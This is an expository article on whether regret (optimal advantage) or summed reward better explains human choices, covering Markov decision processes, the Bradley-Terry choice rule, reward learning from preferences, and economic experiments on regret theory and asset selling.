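# Regret and advantage as explanations of human choices in sequential decisions

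## Sequential decisions, returns and models of noisy choice

In a sequential decision problem, a person makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. Examples include playing chess, driving across a town and treating a patient over several months. Psychologists, economists and engineers often want to infer a person's goal from such choices. This requires a score that explains why the person chose one option over another. One candidate is the reward that the behaviour collected. Another is how far each decision fell short of the best one available at the time, a shortfall that decision theorists call regret. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward, call the negative of one such shortfall the optimal advantage.

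The two scores often rank behaviour in the same order. When they don't, an observer who assumes the wrong score can infer a goal that the person does not have.

### The formal setting

Most work on these questions describes the problem as a Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, introduce in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It has five ingredients:

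- States (s), the situations in which the decision-maker can be.
- Actions (a), the things the decision-maker can do in each state.
- Transitions, the probabilities of each possible next state given the present state and the action.
- Reward (r), a single number that follows each action.
- A discount factor (γ, gamma) between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the present state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces is not quite enough, because the right to castle also depends on whether the king has already moved. The framework has few other restrictions. In Sutton and Barto's examples, an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school.

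A policy is a rule for acting. For every state it gives the probability of each action. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on, with each reward shrunk by the discount factor once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the return finite when the process might never end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at the next step. If a task is sure to end, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards.

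Chance affects the return, so the theory mostly uses its expected value. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s, and it depends on the policy the decision-maker follows from there. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with golf, where each stroke has a reward of −1. On their imaginary hole, a golfer who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6 under that policy. The best play is two drives and a putt, which gives the tee a value of −3.

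The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the case in which the play afterwards is the best possible, and two equations tie the starred quantities together:

Q*(s,a) = the expected value of r + γV*(s′), where s′ is the next state

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions available in s

The value of the next state includes everything the decision-maker can expect after it. A decision-maker who knows V* can therefore find the best action by looking only one step ahead, but computing V* is usually the hard part.

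### Two walkers in a corridor

Most of what follows uses a small example. A corridor has cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a goal at cell 0. A walker in any other cell can step one cell towards the goal or one cell away from it. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting, and the walk ends at the goal. The best policy is to walk straight to cell 0, which takes five steps from cell 5, so V* at cell 5 is −5.

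Two walkers start at cell 5. One takes two steps towards the goal and reaches cell 3, while the other takes two steps away and reaches cell 7.

Each of these short walks is a segment, a stretch of behaviour given as a sequence of states and actions. A two-step segment contains two actions and three states, including the final state. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it, excluding any earlier or later rewards. Both walkers received a reward of −1 for each of two steps, so both segments have a partial return of −2.

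The corridor is a simplified version of the grid-world example that opens *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). In that example too, both segments have a partial return of −2, but only one heads for the goal. Knox and colleagues guess that readers will tend to prefer that one. Most people would probably make the same choice between the two walkers, although the partial returns give them no reason to.

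### A rule for noisy choices

People are not perfectly consistent. Someone who faces the same two options twice may choose differently the second time, and a group of people will rarely be unanimous. Models of choice therefore predict probabilities. The most common one is the logistic choice rule. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

and the odds of choosing A over B are exp(a − b). Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the rule predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. If the difference doubles to 4, the odds rise to about 55 to 1 and the probability to 98%. Mistakes become rarer as the gap widens, but the rule never excludes them altogether.

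The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction as 3 and 1. This property causes a problem discussed later.

The rule has been discovered more than once. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and statisticians generally name it after them. In psychology and economics it is called the Luce-Shepard choice rule, after Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, who published on it in the late 1950s.

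Luce derived the logistic rule from an axiom about menus. Suppose a person choosing from a large menu picks A with probability p(A) and B with probability p(B). The axiom is that removing other items leaves the ratio of p(A) to p(B) unchanged. When only A and B remain, the person therefore chooses A with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each option's score is the logarithm of its original probability, this is the logistic rule.

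Hamilton and colleagues give another derivation, due to I. J. Good, whose only assumption is that odds multiply along a chain. If people favour A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they should favour A over C by 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds therefore add, so the log odds of choosing one option over another are the difference between the two options' scores.

Both assumptions can be disputed as descriptions of people. A rival, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the bell curve in place of the exponential. In practice the two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them tends to matter much less than the choice of score. The logistic rule can take a sum of rewards, a measure of how good each decision was, or something else as the score, and the arguments about regret and return are mostly about which one to use.

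### Fitting a hidden reward

An observer sees only the choices and must infer the scores from them. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 88 choose A. The best-fitting difference between the two options' scores is about 2, because the rule then predicts that 88% of people choose A. The data determine this difference but not the absolute level of the scores.

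A reward function is harder to fit, because the same rewards enter into many comparisons at once and have to explain all of them together. Researchers then let a computer adjust the candidate reward function, little by little, so as to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(first over second) + μ₂ log P(second over first)]

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. The labels μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person preferred the first option, 0 and 1 if the person preferred the second, and one half each for a tie. A candidate that gave a probability of 0.88 to the choice the person made adds 0.13 to the loss. One that gave it 0.12 adds 2.1, so confident wrong predictions increase the loss the most. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood.

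### Actions, praise and preferences

Three kinds of human data lend themselves to this treatment.

In the oldest approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches a person carry out a task and looks for a reward function that makes the person's actions probable. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version in which the probability of a whole course of behaviour grows exponentially with its total reward. This is the logistic rule applied to a choice among all possible courses of behaviour.

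A person can also teach a learner by watching it and giving praise or criticism as it acts. The TAMER system fits a reward function to such feedback.

The remaining kind of data is preferences, where a person looks at two segments and indicates which is better. This suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but most people can recognize one. With such robots, it is also hard to say whether a single action in a single state was good, as the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores. Comparing short clips took people almost no longer than comparing single states and was considerably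 more helpful for learning.

The same score may not explain people's actions, their feedback as teachers and their comparisons of clips. A person who acts is choosing among the moves available at that moment. A teacher may be reacting to whether the learner is improving, and a person comparing two clips sees where each one ends. Evidence about one kind of data can therefore at most suggest what explains the others.

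### The partial-return preference model

A preference model is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. Christiano and colleagues used the logistic rule with partial return as the score:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = exp(Σr in σ₁) / (exp(Σr in σ₁) + exp(Σr in σ₂))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and Σr is the sum of the rewards in each. In their experiments, the segments were film clips one or two seconds long, and a neural network supplied the reward for each moment. They compared the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

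The paper modified the logistic rule to account for human error. The plain rule implies that mistakes almost disappear when one segment is far better than the other. Real raters make errors at some constant rate however easy the comparison, so the fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. The predicted probability of choosing a segment therefore cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap in reward. The formula also leaves out discounting, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in the segment a reward arrives. The paper calls explicit discounting a reasonable alternative.

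Partial return has been the usual assumption ever since. Knox and colleagues list about a dozen influential projects that rely on it, several of which trained large language models on human preferences. Few of these projects tried to defend it as an account of human psychology. Christiano and colleagues noted that their clips generally began from different states, which complicates the interpretation of what people prefer, but they answered that the method learned the tasks anyway.

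In the corridor, both walkers have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. Suppose that 88 out of 100 prefer the walker who approached the goal. An observer who fits a reward function under this model then has to conclude that the reward for a step towards the goal is about 1 higher than for a step away from it. The fitted reward function would match the choices very well, but it would be wrong because every step actually has the same reward.

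### Identifiability

A preference model can also fail because people's choices might not contain enough information to recover the reward function, even if people chose exactly as the model describes. A model is identifiable if unlimited data generated by the model would be enough to recover its hidden quantity, up to a stated equivalence. Identifiability depends only on the model's formula, so a model can be identifiable without describing people accurately, or vice versa.

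Identifiability has to be defined up to some equivalence between reward functions, because the exact reward function usually can't be recovered. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Yu and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour. Knox and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, since someone who wants to reproduce good behaviour needs nothing more. Their definition uses a hypothetical dataset in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, with preferences generated by the model. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that minimises the loss on that dataset has the same optimal policies as the true combination.

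The partial-return model does not always pass this test, as the corridor shows. If we add 2 to every reward, each step has a reward of 1 instead of -1, and the partial return of every two-step segment rises by 4. The differences between segments of equal length don't change, so neither do the predicted preferences between them. But the best policy is now to keep walking forever and never enter cell 0. An observer therefore can't learn from any number of such preferences whether the walker should reach the goal quickly or avoid it.

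The problem arises only when behaviour can affect how long the task lasts. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the ranking of policies does not change. The ranking also stays the same if every run takes a fixed number of steps. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers who use the partial-return model so often fix the length of their tasks.

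## Regret in decision theory

Decision theorists scored choices by their shortfall long before reinforcement learning existed. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, the American statistician Leonard Savage (1951) set out a rule for keeping the shortfall small, which the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans had proposed in 1948. The rule is for a single decision whose payoff depends on the state of the world. A state here is one way that chance might turn out, such as sun or rain, and not a situation that the decision-maker passes through, as in a Markov decision process. The decision-maker knows each option's payoff in each state but has no probabilities for the states.

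### Minimising the largest regret

Suppose a stallholder at a fair has to decide in the morning what to sell, and the profit depends on the weather.

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | £80 | £20 |
| Soup | £40 | £50 |

A cautious stallholder might compare the worst cases and choose soup, which never earns less than £40, over ice cream, which could earn as little as £20. But this rule, known as maximin, does not account for what the stallholder gives up. If soup earned £21 in any weather, maximin would still select it, although the stallholder would earn £59 less than with ice cream on a sunny day and only £1 more on a rainy one.

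Savage's rule accounts for the forgone profit. The stallholder subtracts each payoff from the best payoff in the same column to get the regret for that option in that weather.

| | Regret in sun | Regret in rain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| Soup | £40 | £0 | £40 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is ice cream.

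Now suppose the stallholder could also sell umbrellas, which would earn nothing in the sun and £90 in the rain. The best payoff in the rain rises from £50 to £90, so the regrets in that column change.

| | Regret in sun | Regret in rain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | £0 | £70 | £70 |
| Soup | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Umbrellas | £80 | £0 | £80 |

The stallholder should now sell soup. Umbrellas have the largest regret, so nobody following the rule would sell them, yet adding them to the options reverses the choice between ice cream and soup. Decision theorists call this menu dependence. Luce's axiom, from which he derived the logistic choice rule, excludes it. Maximin and maximising expected profit don't have this problem. If sun and rain are equally likely, ice cream has an expected profit of £50 and soup and umbrellas £45 each, so ice cream is the best choice with or without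 umbrellas.

Menu dependence is a flaw if the stallholder cares only about profit, since umbrellas are then irrelevant to the choice between ice cream and soup, but if missed opportunities matter in themselves, a new opportunity to miss is a good reason to reconsider. Savage eventually gave up on minimax rules for a broader reason. In the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of the school that defines probability as long-run frequency. By then he thought careful study led almost inevitably to personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes, for example, that it will rain. A stallholder who has such probabilities can simply maximise an expected value.

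### Regret theory

Minimax regret is advice. In 1982, economists began to use regret to describe what people actually do.

The standard account of choice under uncertainty was expected utility theory. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, and predicts that people choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. People often violate this prediction, and the usual explanation was that the calculation is too demanding. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, David Bell (1982) suggested instead that people care about regret as well as money. They can feel regret when they learn that another option would have turned out better. Someone who gives up some money to avoid this regret will look inconsistent to an observer who counts only the money. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a very similar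 theory in the same year.

In regret theory, a person compares two options state by state. The person chooses A over B when

Σ pⱼ Q(u(aⱼ) − u(bⱼ)) > 0

where pⱼ is the probability of state j, and aⱼ and bⱼ are what A and B would pay in that state. The function Q converts a difference in utility into a weight in the decision. It is unrelated to the action value Q(s,a), despite the shared letter.

Q increases with the difference and is skew-symmetric, which means that Q(−d) = −Q(d). Being ahead by d counts in favour of an option exactly as much as being behind by d counts against it, so comparing A with B always gives the opposite result to comparing B with A. Q is also convex for positive differences. Its curve gets steeper as the difference grows, so one large difference has more weight than two differences half its size. Economists call this convexity regret aversion. If Q were a straight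 line, the formula would reduce to expected utility.

*A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2007) describes an equivalent version that is closer to the psychology. Getting x and missing y has a utility of u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)), where R adds pleasure if x is better than y and subtracts it if x is worse. Setting Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d) gives the formula above.

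Regret aversion can explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose a £10 ticket has a 1 in 200 chance of winning £1,000, and a £10 premium insures against a 1 in 200 chance of losing £1,000. Each purchase costs £10 but is worth £5 on average. Someone for whom each extra pound matters less than the last may buy the insurance but not the ticket. For expected utility theory to explain both purchases, the utility curve has to get flatter as wealth rises over some ranges and steeper over others.

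In regret theory, the two purchases can be the same problem. With probability 1/200, the buyer ends up £990 better off than by not buying, and otherwise £10 worse off. If utility equals money and Q squares the difference, keeping its sign, the rare event contributes 990²/200, or about 4,900, in favour of buying, and the common one contributes about 100 against. So the person makes both purchases. Squaring is an extreme choice of Q, but a power of 1.2 would be enough.

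The calculation depends on which outcomes fall in the same state. If two bets on a coin toss both win on heads, a person who wins one would also have won the other. If one wins on heads and the other on tails, a person who loses would have won with the other bet and can regret the choice. Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear theory, also from 1982, has a similar mathematical form. But as Bleichrodt and colleagues point out, it applies to probability distributions over outcomes, so which outcomes fall in the same state does not matter.

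### Preferences that go in circles

Most theories of choice assume that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. Regret theory doesn't guarantee this, because each pair of options has its own differences in outcomes. The three options below come from an experiment in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991). The column headings give the probability of each state.

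| | 40% | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| B | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| C | £5 | £5 | £5 |

With the squared Q from the last example, the comparisons come out as follows:

- A against B: 0.4 × 2.5² − 0.3 × 4.5² + 0.3 × 2² = −2.4, so the person chooses B.
- B against C: 0.7 × 2.5² − 0.3 × 4² = −0.4, so the person chooses C.
- A against C: 0.4 × 5² − 0.6 × 2² = 7.6, so the person chooses A.

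The person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. When the person compares A with C, the £5 gap in the first column outweighs everything else. Loomes and colleagues prove that, for options arranged like these, regret aversion allows a cycle only in this direction.

A traditional objection is that such a person is a "money pump". Someone holding A would pay a little to swap it for B, then pay to swap B for C and C for A, and would end up with A again and less money. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), replied that the objection treats every swap as a separate choice between two options. They extended the theory to larger sets of options and showed that under this version the person does not cycle forever and nobody can bankrupt them this way.

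Loomes and colleagues tested whether people's choices actually cycle. In earlier experiments, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot at a large prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot. This could be a sign of intransitive preferences, but several economists pointed out that the pricing procedure alone might cause the pattern. Loomes and colleagues therefore did not ask for prices. They had 200 people each make 20 choices between pairs of options, and 15 of those choices formed five sets of three. Each person drew a sealed envelope containing a number from 1 to 100, which determined the state of the world. At the end, the roll of a twenty-sided die selected one choice to play for real money. People could look through all the questions beforehand and revise their answers, which made careless cycles less likely.

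Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the direction that regret theory predicts and 19 only in the other, whereas random mistakes should produce cycles in both directions equally often. Another 11 did both and 72 never cycled. For the options in the table, 28 out of 100 people made the predicted cycle and one made its opposite. This imbalance is evidence of a systematic tendency, but not of a general habit, because cycles made up only 14% to 29% of responses, depending on the options.

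### Other explanations of the cycles

In 1993, Chris Starmer and Sugden found a problem with this kind of evidence. They showed that people give an event more weight when they see it as two separate events with the same total probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that this event-splitting effect could account for a substantial part of the support for regret theory. For example, one choice in the 1991 experiment displayed an £8 prize in two columns, each with a 30% chance, beside an £18 prize in a single column. A person who partly counts the columns will lean towards the £8 option, which is one of the choices in the predicted cycle.

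In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden reported four further experiments. They found the same lopsided pattern of cycles and showed that event-splitting did not produce it. But the cycles were more frequent and more lopsided when people saw the options in a table with one column per state than when they read a separate description of each option.

That last result is hard to interpret. A table makes it easy to compare options state by state, as regret theory assumes people do, but the theory's formula does not include layout. If people make these comparisons mainly when a table lines them up, the theory may not describe many decisions outside the laboratory.

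Other researchers found cycles in the opposite direction. Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, observed cycles in both directions among the same people in the same experiment, so regret aversion can't be the only cause. In 2010, Loomes also proposed a model in which people exaggerate whichever difference looks larger, in probabilities as well as in payoffs. The model predicts many of the same cycles without assuming regret. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) wrote that there was still no consensus that any situation produces substantial violations of transitivity, such as these cycles.

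### Measuring regret aversion directly

The early experiments gave everyone the same options, but options that should make one person cycle may not make another do so. To account for these differences, researchers needed to measure u and Q for each person.

Bleichrodt and colleagues worked out a way to do this, which they published in 2010. The figures here are from their 2007 manuscript. They first looked for sums of money that are equally spaced in utility. A student chose between two options:

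- €200 with a probability of one third, and €100 otherwise
- a larger sum with a probability of one third, and only €40 otherwise

A computer adjusted the larger sum until the student was indifferent, which for the median student was at €390. It then replaced the €200 with that sum and repeated the procedure, which gave €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220. Each increase compensates for the same drop from €100 to €40, so all the increases add the same utility, whatever the shape of Q.

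In the next stage, the computer searched for the probability p at which a student was indifferent between two bets. One paid €610 with probability p, and the other paid €390 in the remaining cases. Each bet paid €200 when it lost. Since €390 is one step of utility above €200 and €610 is two steps, indifference means that p × Q(two steps) = (1 − p) × Q(one step). If Q were linear, p would be one third, and regret aversion requires a lower p. The median p was 0.40, so Q(two steps) was only about 1.5 times Q(one step).

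That is the opposite of regret aversion. The results for larger differences fit the theory better. Three, four and five steps counted for 2.25, 3.18 and 4.33 times as much as one, so each further step added more than the one before. Of the 56 students in the analysis, 41 had a Q that was concave at the start, and 42 had one that was convex afterwards, as regret aversion predicts. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that small sums may not arouse regret, or that students started from even chances and adjusted too little.

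The result also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they checked the weight of two steps with a different pair of bets, one of which guaranteed at least €610, the median answer implied a weight of about 2.8 instead of 1.5. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that students took the guaranteed sum as a reference point and treated anything less as a loss, an effect that regret theory leaves out.

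The measured functions did help to predict another well-known anomaly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had offered people a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a bet with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people (82%) chose the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. Under expected utility theory this should make no difference, but 83% chose the option with the chance of 2,500. Using the functions measured in their own students, Bleichrodt and colleagues predicted majorities for the same options, but much smaller ones, of 54% and 64%.

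Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, tailored the options to each person to make intransitive choices as likely as possible to appear. For each of 54 students, they measured sums of money equally spaced in utility and built sets of three options from them. In the following set, each column has a probability of one third, and the numbers are steps of utility above the student's starting sum.

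| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A is two steps ahead of B in one column and one step behind in each of the other two. The same is true of B compared with C, and of C compared with A. Someone with a linear Q would be indifferent among all three. A regret-averse person gives the two-step lead more weight than the two one-step deficits combined, and so should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

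Most of the students had a convex Q, but few of them cycled. Across 14 such sets, between 6% and 20% of students made a cycle in either direction, and the predicted direction was no more common than the other. Students with a more convex Q did not make more of the predicted cycles. Among students whose Q was clearly curved, the curvature was somewhat related to the direction of the cycles, but none of them cycled more than three times. Noise is unlikely to explain the result. Baillon and colleagues simulated regret-averse people who make errors, and the simulated people cycled more than 25% of the time in every version and about half the time in the more realistic ones.

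Prospect theory predicted the students' choices better. In Kahneman and Tversky's theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities, but they evaluate each option on its own, so their preferences remain transitive. Baillon and colleagues found no reason to give up transitivity, but they leave open whether people also compare options state by state.

Han Bleichrodt, who worked on both measurements, nevertheless argued in a 2015 retrospective with Peter Wakker, *Regret Theory: A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives*, that Loomes and Sugden's 1982 paper was historically significant. That judgement is compatible with the poor results on cycles. Regret theory gave economists a precise account of how people might compare options with each other, which made the later experimental tests possible.

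### Regret felt, anticipated and computed

Researchers use the word regret for a feeling, for the expectation of that feeling, and for a number that an observer calculates. The stallholder example illustrates all three. Suppose the only options are ice cream and soup, sun and rain are equally likely, and the stallholder sells ice cream but it rains.

The stallholder may feel regret on seeing people looking for something hot. This feeling comes too late to affect the morning's decision, although it may affect the next one. Anticipated regret can affect the decision itself, because a stallholder who imagines a rainy afternoon may choose soup to avoid regretting the choice later. Bell's theory and the experiments on cycles concern anticipated regret and provide little evidence about how people feel afterwards.

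An observer can calculate regret without assuming anything about feelings. If a vendor sells ice cream in the rain and earns £20, when soup would have earned £50, the regret is £30. This is ex post regret, which is how much less the chosen option gave, given how chance turned out, than another option would have given. Every entry in Savage's regret tables is an ex post regret for one possible state of the world.

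Ex post regret depends on luck as well as on the quality of the decision. Ice cream had an expected profit of £50 and soup £45, so the stallholder chose well but was unlucky. To judge the decision alone, an observer can compare expected profits instead. The shortfall is then zero for ice cream and £5 for soup, whatever the weather. This measure also avoids the menu dependence of Savage's rule, because subtracting every option's expected profit from the same best figure cannot change how the options rank. Segment regret applies this kind of comparison to each step of a longer course of behaviour.

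## Regret across a series of choices

The stallholder made one decision and then waited for the weather. In a series of decisions, people may plan each step to avoid regret at the end. They may also face similar choices repeatedly, and an observer can then add up what they lost by not sticking to the best option.

### Plans that come undone

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student who has an exam in two days. The student can study both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play both days. The exam may be easy or hard, and the student has no probabilities for either. In one set of payoffs that fits the example, each day of play is worth 4 units of utility. If the exam is hard, studying both days gains 11 units, because the student does much better than everyone else, and never studying loses 6 units.

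| | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Play both days | 8 | 2 | 9 |

The best payoff is 8 if the exam is easy and 11 if it is hard, which gives the regrets in the last column. A student who follows Savage's rule therefore plans to play today and study tomorrow.

By tomorrow, the student can no longer study on both days. If the student compares only the two plans that remain, the best payoff for a hard exam falls from 11 to 4. Studying now has a largest regret of 4 and playing has a largest regret of 2, so the student plays again. The student has lost an option but learned nothing new about the exam, much as the stallholder's choice changed when umbrellas became an option. An observer who sees two days of play might conclude that the student never meant to study.

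If the student still counts the lost option, the regrets on the second day are still 7 for studying and 9 for playing, so the student keeps to the plan. Halpern and Leung prove that the same holds for anyone who learns nothing new along the way and measures regret against every plan that was open at the start. The regrets never change, so the plan that was best at the start stays best among those that remain.

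Many decision theorists think it irrational to care about options that are no longer available. On their view, a person should consider only the part of the decision tree that starts at the present choice. Halpern and Leung reply that people do look back, for example when they compare a new job with what another career might have offered. They add that looking back arguably makes the student more rational, since it prevents the procrastination.

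A student can also avoid the problem by foreseeing that playing today would lead to playing tomorrow. The choice is then between studying on both days, where the largest regret is 8, and playing on both, where it is 9, so the student starts studying at once. Economists call such a person sophisticated. A sophisticated student gives up the plan with the lowest regret because they can't trust themselves to carry it out.

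New information can also upset a plan, as Hayashi (2008) recognised in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*. In another version of the exam example, the student learns after the first day whether the exam will be hard or easy, but not whether it will be long or short. Halpern and Leung's student considers several possible sets of probabilities and gives some more weight than others. This student plans to study on the second day, but after the first day prefers to play, whether the exam will be hard or easy. Counting lost options does not prevent this reversal.

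None of this happens to a student who assigns a single probability to each possibility, updates it in the standard way and minimises expected regret. Minimising expected regret is then the same as maximising expected payoff, so lost options don't affect the student's choices.

Someone who does count lost options has to decide what they were worth, which depends on what the person would have done next. In *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Krähmer and Stone (2005) give the example of someone who studied economics instead of philosophy and must now choose an occupation. To know how much they might regret the degree, this person must guess which occupation they would have chosen as a philosopher. That philosopher would have had to make a similar guess about the economist. Krähmer and Stone treat the economist and the philosopher as players in a game and look for choices that make both guesses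 correct, which they call a regret equilibrium.

In this model, the pain of doing worse than another choice would have done outweighs the pleasure of doing better, so people prefer not to learn about options they rejected. Suppose an investor has put money into one of two similar funds and now has more to invest. Each fund reports its results only to its own investors. Choosing the same fund again avoids finding out how the other one did, so the investor may stay even when the evidence suggests the other fund is better. But switching would bring the investor's total closer to what it would have been with the other fund from the start, which makes up for a missed opportunity. The model predicts that the investor will stay if the new sum is small and become more likely to switch as it grows.

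### Selling below a past peak

Deciding when to sell an asset is a good test of these ideas because the seller must choose between selling and waiting at every moment until the sale. *Too Proud to Stop* (Strack and Viefers, 2021) studied this decision with 44 students in Berlin. The figures here come from an earlier working paper, Viefers and Strack (2014).

Each student played 65 rounds. The price started at 40 and moved twice a second, rising by 6% with 52% probability and otherwise falling by slightly less than 6%. Each move also had a 0.7% chance of ending the round and leaving an unsold asset worthless. A student who sold earned the price minus 40. At the end, the computer drew one round at random and paid the student for it.

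The past movements of such a price don't affect its future movements, so a price worth accepting now is worth accepting at any other time. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore sets a cut-off and sells the first time the price reaches it, which means they never sell below an earlier peak. For a seller who cares only about the average payoff, the cut-off is 128.3.

Viefers and Strack compared this seller with one who regrets having missed the highest price so far. The regretful seller's score for a sale is

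u(price at sale − 40) − κ × u(highest price so far − 40)

where κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is the weight on regret. Regret lowers the cut-off, because waiting could produce a new peak that the seller then fails to catch. But if the seller never makes a mistake, nobody can detect the regret. The seller still sells the first time the price reaches the cut-off, just as a more cautious person without regret would.

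The effect of regret can be seen only after the seller makes a mistake. Suppose the cut-off is 90, but the seller fails to sell at that price, and the price climbs to 100 and then drops to 92. A seller without regret will take 92. A regretful seller has already missed 100, and waiting can't add to that regret unless the price rises above 100. The seller had been willing to settle for 90 for fear of missing a new peak. That fear is gone for now, so the seller holds out for 100, as long as they would have wanted at least 100 without any regret.

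The students sold in 1,279 rounds, and the other rounds ended before they sold. Only 25% of sales came the first time the price reached the level at which the student sold. In 58% of sales, the price was below an earlier peak, though seldom by more than two or three moves.

Slow reactions could produce the same pattern. Viefers and Strack therefore fitted a model that included risk aversion, regret, random errors and a chance of inattention at every move. The estimated weight on regret, κ, averaged 0.10, and the highest estimate was 0.36. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the model with regret did better than the one without it for 22 of the 44 students. Viefers and Strack conclude in the working paper that regret largely determines many people's decisions to sell. An average weight of 0.10 and a better fit for half the students seem to me to support only the weaker claim that regret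 affects some people's decisions.

The students kept watching the price after they sold, so they could also have regretted selling too early. If they measured this regret against the peak of the whole round, it should not have affected their decisions, because that peak is the same no matter when they sell. *Dynamic Regret Avoidance* (Fioretti, Vostroknutov and Coricelli, 2022) tested whether people try to avoid such regret anyway.

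In the experiment, 154 people in Trento each sold an asset in 48 markets. In half of the markets, participants could watch the price after selling, and they knew beforehand which markets these were. Each new price was 60% of the old one plus 40% of a random number between €0 and €10, so high prices tended to fall back towards €5. The participants knew this formula and had practised with it. Anyone who understood it could see that, once they knew the current price, an earlier peak did not help predict later prices.

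Earlier peaks still mattered. At a given current price and time, each extra euro in the past peak multiplied the odds of holding on by about 1.9 in markets where participants could not watch the later price, and by about 1.5 in the other markets. Participants also held on more when they could expect a higher future peak, even where they would never see it, perhaps because they hoped to sell at it. Only the additional effect in markets with later prices suggests regret, and in these regressions it was less than half as large and only weakly significant.

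Fioretti and colleagues also fitted a model of the whole sequence of decisions. In markets with later prices, regret depended on the past peak, the expected future peak and the product of the two. The two peaks each had a weight of about 1.5 and the product had a weight of about −0.2, so each peak mattered less when the other was high. By these estimates, the past peak had almost no effect when the expected future peak was at its average of €7.64, but it mattered when the expected future peak was lower, as happens towards the end of a market. Fioretti and colleagues conclude that people switch between the two kinds of regret. That conclusion depends on including the product, because the past peak had no significant effect in these markets without it.

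People could hold out for a past peak without feeling or expecting regret. They may treat the peak as a reference point, so that any sale below it looks like a loss, or they may expect the price to return to it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues examined real sales of stocks and homes. Compared with stocks that had lost value since purchase, those that had gained but stood below a past peak were about 50% more likely to be sold, and those that had gained and passed the peak were 130% more likely. But the further a stock had fallen from its peak, the more likely investors were to buy more of it, which suggests that some expected it to recover.

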